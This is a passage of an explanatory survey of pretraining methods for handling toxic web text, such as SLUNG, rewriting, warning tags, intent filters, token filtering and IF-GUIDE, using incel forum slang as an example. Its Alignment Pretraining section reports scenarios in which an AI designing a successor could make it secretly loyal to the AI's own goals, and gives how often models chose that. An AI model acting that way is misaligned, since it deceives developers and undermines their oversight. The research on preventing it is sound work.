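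Models trained on data filtered with clean replacements were the best at detecting offensive text, although the team had expected filtering to weaken this ability. Their scores on four detection tasks were 2.5 per cent higher than with unfiltered training, compared with gains of 1.4 per cent for MEDA and 1.3 per cent for INST. In a separate test, the team deleted the toxic documents, 2.5 per cent of the total, without replacing them, and detection fell by 8 per cent. That is a large loss for such a small deletion, but it comes from one comparison of small models and needs repeating.

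These results complicate the findings of Longpre and colleagues, who reported losses in toxicity identification at every threshold. But the filters differed in severity, as a threshold of 0.5 removed about 4 per cent of NVIDIA's samples and 24 per cent of the documents in C4. A mild filter may do little harm to toxicity identification if its makers replace the removed text.

Google used a related technique for its PaLM 2 model, adding special markers called control tokens to pretraining text to indicate toxicity (Rathi and Radford, 2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*).

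### Reading abuse without learning to write it

Training on labelled toxic text still teaches a model to produce abuse. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduces SLUNG, a method intended to avoid this. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to predict each token and then uses it as context for predicting later ones. SLUNG keeps toxic tokens as context but does not reward the model for predicting them.

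Ordinary training minimizes the loss −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct next token, and so raises *p*. One version of SLUNG sets the loss on toxic tokens to zero, and the other replaces it with −log(1 − *p*), so that training lowers *p*. When *p* is 0.2, the ordinary loss is 1.61 and the two SLUNG losses are 0 and 0.22. Both versions still train the model to predict harmless words that follow an insult. If the next reply is "he means women", a model that has inferred what the insult meant will predict that reply better.

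The team took OLMo 1B shortly before the end of its pretraining and completed the pretraining with about 212 million tokens of Reddit text mixed in, all from documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. One model trained on this text in the ordinary way, which improved its toxicity identification but made its output significantly more toxic than that of any other version. Both SLUNG models identified toxicity better than this model and produced less toxic output.

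Another model, given only the non-toxic sentences from the Reddit documents, did not get better at identifying toxicity. This makes it less likely that the gains in the HateBERT and Harvard experiments, which had no such control, came from informal forum style alone, at least for identifying toxicity. The control is imperfect because the non-toxic sentences came to only 97 million tokens.

On harmless Reddit text, the model penalised for toxic tokens had a perplexity of 17.9, compared with 17.1 for the model whose loss on those tokens was set to zero. Training a model to avoid a forum's insults can evidently also make it worse at predicting how people there normally write.

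In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts about invented authors but set the loss on the authors' names to zero. The model answered 20.8 per cent of questions about the authors fully correctly and used an author's name in 4.1 per cent of its answers. After ordinary training, the figures were 28.2 and 34.3 per cent. A model might similarly learn what "foid" means without learning to use it. That would suit a moderation tool, but the model would probably write a poor incel character because it was never trained to produce the vocabulary.

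### Rewriting with context and warnings

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages and preserve their facts. They scored pages from 0 (safest) to 5. Llama 3.1 8B turned pages with scores of 1 to 3 into lessons, podcasts or conversations that explained the dangers. Pages scoring 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, which the team then turned into "moral education" articles. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to predict the new text in the same way as its other training text.

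The team also inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe passages, covering about 5 per cent of the text. During generation, a procedure called SafeBeam compared several possible continuations and discarded the half most likely to lead to the tag.

After pretraining, every model received safety training and then fine-tuning on mathematics, which is harmless in itself but often weakens safety training. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

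| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8 |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8 |
| Safe pages plus rewritten pages | 33.6 |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1 |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0 |
| The same plus tags, with SafeBeam | about 8 |

Filtering alone left the model less robust than no filtering. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never encountered unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. But the gap is only five points, and keeping only the safest pages is a much stricter rule than an ordinary toxicity filter. Refusing to help with malware or fraud is also a different skill from understanding an incel's post.

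Rewriting can remove details too. One original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewritten version is a conversation between a parent and a child. The excerpt in the paper explains that lynching was cruel and connected to racism but leaves out the city, the year and the souvenir trade. An incel thread rewritten this way might teach a model that incels demean women but none of the slang they use. The experiment provides little evidence about that risk because the team rewrote pages from FineWeb-Edu, whose educational filter would already have excluded most forum threads.

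### A quiz on rewritten 4chan posts

In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), Jiang, Araújo and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an actual fringe forum and stayed closer to the original text. They took a message and a reply from each of 100,000 threads on /pol/ and had Gemini 1.5 Pro remove the toxic content while changing as little as possible. The average Perspective toxicity score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 for conversations Gemini invented from scratch.

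Gemini also extracted facts about the world from the original messages and turned them into questions. A smaller Gemini model, fine-tuned on the cleaned messages, answered 92 per cent of 5,000 such questions correctly, more than before fine-tuning. This is the closest known test of whether a model can learn a forum's content from a cleaned copy.

The quiz can miss information that the cleaning removed, because the same instructions governed both the cleaning and the choice of facts to test. If Gemini didn't classify the meaning of a slang word as a fact about the world, the quiz would not cover it. For example, replacing "foid" with "woman" would preserve a sentence's basic meaning but remove the word that a moderator needs to understand. Jiang and colleagues also report no score for a model trained on the raw messages, so the quiz can't show how much information was lost in the cleaning.

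Some of the board's conversational manner survived. Gemini 1.5 Pro, used to detect machine-written replies, missed 31 per cent of those from the fine-tuned model, compared with 4.2 per cent before fine-tuning. But replies could sound more human without sounding like a regular on /pol/, and neither the board's users nor a specialist judged them.

Rewriting a data set also takes a lot of computing, in the worst case about a third of what is needed to train a model on it. However, developers can use smaller models for the rewriting and reuse the cleaned data.

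### When to introduce the rewritten text

The timing experiment by Sam and colleagues used rewritten text from *Safety Pretraining*. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model that first received this text 20 per cent of the way through pretraining was the safest with ordinary text generation. With SafeBeam, introducing the text from the start worked best, perhaps because the model had longer to connect the warning tag with unsafe text.

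The results were different for adversarial prompts. Against GCG, the attack that the Harvard team also used, models that began training on rewritten material at the 20 or 60 per cent mark were much more robust than the others when they used SafeBeam, but timing made no clear difference with ordinary generation. There is no single best time to start. A later start also means less rewritten material in total, but the researchers argue that quantity alone can't explain the results because safety didn't rise steadily with the amount.

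Rewriting unsafe pages instead of deleting them may preserve facts that the safe text lacks. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, a model whose training included rewritten pages from the start scored 12.7 per cent, against 6.0 per cent for one trained only on safe text. But the two models' average scores over seven general tests differed by only about one point, and none of the tests covered online communities.

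### Filters that look for intent

A more precise filter could make rewriting unnecessary for many pages. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft built one with three labels instead of two, described in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025). It labels pages "safe" if they don't involve a harmful subject, "topical" if they discuss one, as a news report or a study of extremism does, and "toxic" if they promote one. A developer can then delete the toxic pages and train a model on the rest as usual.

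Toxic pages, which promote harmful subjects, made up 2.1 to 4.1 per cent of the web corpora the team examined, while topical pages, which discuss those subjects, made up 3.4 to 10.6 per cent. A filter that confused the two could therefore delete more discussion than promotion.

On 491 pages labelled by two experts, a detailed prompt for GPT-4o detected toxic pages with an F1 of 83, compared with 63 for Perspective. Its F1 for hate and violence was only 67, largely because it misclassified pages that report someone's hateful remarks without endorsing them. HarmFormer, a small classifier that the team trained to do the same job cheaply, scored 51 in that category against the prompt's labels. Its recall of 44 per cent and precision of 59 per cent mean that, for every 100 hateful pages, it would catch 44 and wrongly flag about 31 others.

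These filters struggle with the category that matters most for fringe forums. A thread in which members explain "truecel" also fits neither the topical nor the toxic label well, since the members may define the term accurately while endorsing the outlook behind it. Mendu and colleagues tested how well their filters sort pages, which does not show whether a model trained on the pages they keep would understand extremist communities better.

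### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of pages. They used medical knowledge as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to keep it out of models while preserving nearby subjects such as biology. A classifier flagged medical tokens using the words on both sides, so it could tell a biological virus from a computer virus. In one version, the model could read the flagged tokens but did not learn to predict them, as in the first form of SLUNG. The other version also replaced each flagged token with a blank placeholder, so the model never saw it.

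The second version removed far more knowledge than deleting whole documents did. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on unfiltered text could match the filtered model's performance on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions but got only slightly worse at biology.

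The filtered models could still recognise medicine as a subject. After training to refuse medical questions, the model with blanked tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing ordinary requests more often. Filtering toxic text, however, has been found to weaken toxicity identification. Rathi and Radford explain that the refusal task only requires a model to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is harder to identify because a model has seen most of the words in harmless contexts. In support of this, their filtered models struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, two subjects that had both become unfamiliar.

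Incel slang includes both invented words and ordinary words with new meanings. A model that had never learned the slang might detect that "foid" is unfamiliar, but it would not detect anything unusual about "roping" or "cope". Recognising "foid" as unfamiliar would still not help the model tell a joke from a threat.

### Penalising the tokens that cause toxicity

*IF-GUIDE* looks for training tokens that make a model write abuse, whether or not the tokens look abusive themselves. It scores each token by how much more that token promotes toxic continuations of prompts than non-toxic ones. The scores come from influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if a piece of training text counted for slightly more. The method then marks the highest-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2 per cent of the corpus.

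The model then read the full text, learned to predict the unmarked tokens and received a penalty for predicting the marked ones. The penalty adds log *p* to the loss, where *p* is the probability the model gives a marked token, so training can lower the loss without limit by pushing *p* towards zero. SLUNG's penalty is gentler because it can't fall below zero.

The table gives results for a model of about a billion parameters trained on part of OpenWebText. Toxic output is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more on a toxicity classifier.

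| Method | Toxic output (%) | Perplexity | Last-word accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.1 | 18.7 | 50.9 |
| Toxic examples replaced with clean text | 35.7 | 18.6 | 49.1 |
| Preference training afterwards | 43.3 | 19.1 | 54.4 |
| Penalty on marked tokens | 6.5 | 22.2 | 46.4 |

The penalty cut toxic output far more than filtering did, but made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The perplexity and accuracy tests excluded toxic examples, so the loss of performance on toxic text is unknown and may well be greater.

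These results seem at first to contradict the idea, associated with *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, that a model must represent toxicity well in order to avoid it. According to *IF-GUIDE*, the penalised models "do not encode toxic representations across their layers". The researchers tested this on 426 prompts for which the ordinary model predicted a toxic next word, estimating what each layer of the network would have predicted. The average probability of the toxic words never rose above 0.004 in the penalised model, compared with a peak of about 0.16 in the ordinary model.

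A second test suggests the opposite. The researchers found the direction that separated the model's activations on toxic prompts from those on harmless ones, then steered the model along it. This made the ordinary model's output more toxic. It had no effect on the penalised model, but steering that model in the opposite direction made toxic output certain. The researchers conclude that the penalised model had learned a direction that suppresses toxicity. Such a model must still distinguish toxic contexts from harmless ones in some way. It appears not to prepare toxic words in its inner layers, but this does not mean it has no representation of toxicity.

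The results also don't show that a model can avoid writing abuse without being exposed to any in training, because the penalised models processed the marked tokens and received a training signal from each one. The main evaluation covers toxic output, fluency and resistance to attack, but not toxicity identification. SLUNG's results suggest that discouraging a model from writing abuse need not make it worse at recognising abuse, but it is unknown whether that holds under a penalty this strong.

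### Adding good examples

*Alignment Pretraining* takes the opposite approach to filtering by adding training examples of the behaviour a developer wants. It studies how AI systems behave, not abuse on forums. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and gave them scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

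A base model trained on unfiltered text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. Removing most text about AI, including stories of evil machines, lowered this to 31 per cent. Keeping that text and adding invented documents about AI systems behaving well, equal to about 1 per cent of the corpus, lowered it to 9 per cent. On questions for which the team had written no matching documents, the figures were 40, 22 and 6 per cent, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. The advantage persisted after post-training.

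The researchers note that another result resembles the Harvard finding. Adding documents about AI systems behaving badly made the base model choose the bad action 51 per cent of the time, up from its earlier rate, but after post-training this model chose it less often than the one trained on unfiltered text.

A developer could try the same approach with forums by keeping hostile threads and adding many examples of people answering abuse calmly or explaining a slur without using it as one. The added examples might change how a model behaves, but they would teach it slang only if they contained it. The size of the effect may also not carry over, because choosing between two described actions is very different from continuing an insult in a chat.

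### One thread, four treatments

This hypothetical comparison uses the invented incel thread from earlier, which defines two words and contains one dissenting post and two abusive ones. Suppose the words are "truecel" and "foid", the thread has 1,000 tokens, and a token classifier marks 40 of them, all in the abusive posts.

| Treatment | What the model sees | What it learns to predict | What it could learn about the forum |
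|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | Nothing | Only what other pages report |
| Labelling | A toxic label and all 1,000 tokens | All 1,000 tokens | The definitions, the argument, the dissent and the abuse |
| Rewriting | A new text about the thread | The new text | The members' outlook, and any slang the rewriter quotes |
| Token filtering, with marked tokens visible | All 1,000 tokens | The 960 unmarked tokens | The definitions, the argument, the dissent and most of the style |

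Labelling keeps the most material, but one label covers the whole thread, so the model would learn to associate the definitions and the dissenting post with toxicity. A user who asked for non-toxic output might then get a worse explanation of "truecel". Labelling each post separately would reduce this problem. Rewriting would probably suit a general chatbot better than a moderation tool, since the rewritten text can include an explanation of what is wrong with the forum's outlook but may lose the evidence of how members talk.

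Token filtering looks like the best compromise in the table only because the classifier didn't mark the slang. Suppose it also marks "foid", which appears 12 times in the harmless posts. If the marked tokens stay visible, the model learns to predict 948 tokens, but "foid" remains in its input, so it can still learn that "a woman" follows in the definition. If blanks replace them, the definition becomes "[blank] means a woman", and the model can't connect the meaning to the word. A filter applied to the whole corpus would also blank "foid" in news reports and academic papers. The model could then learn less about the word than if the developer had deleted the thread.
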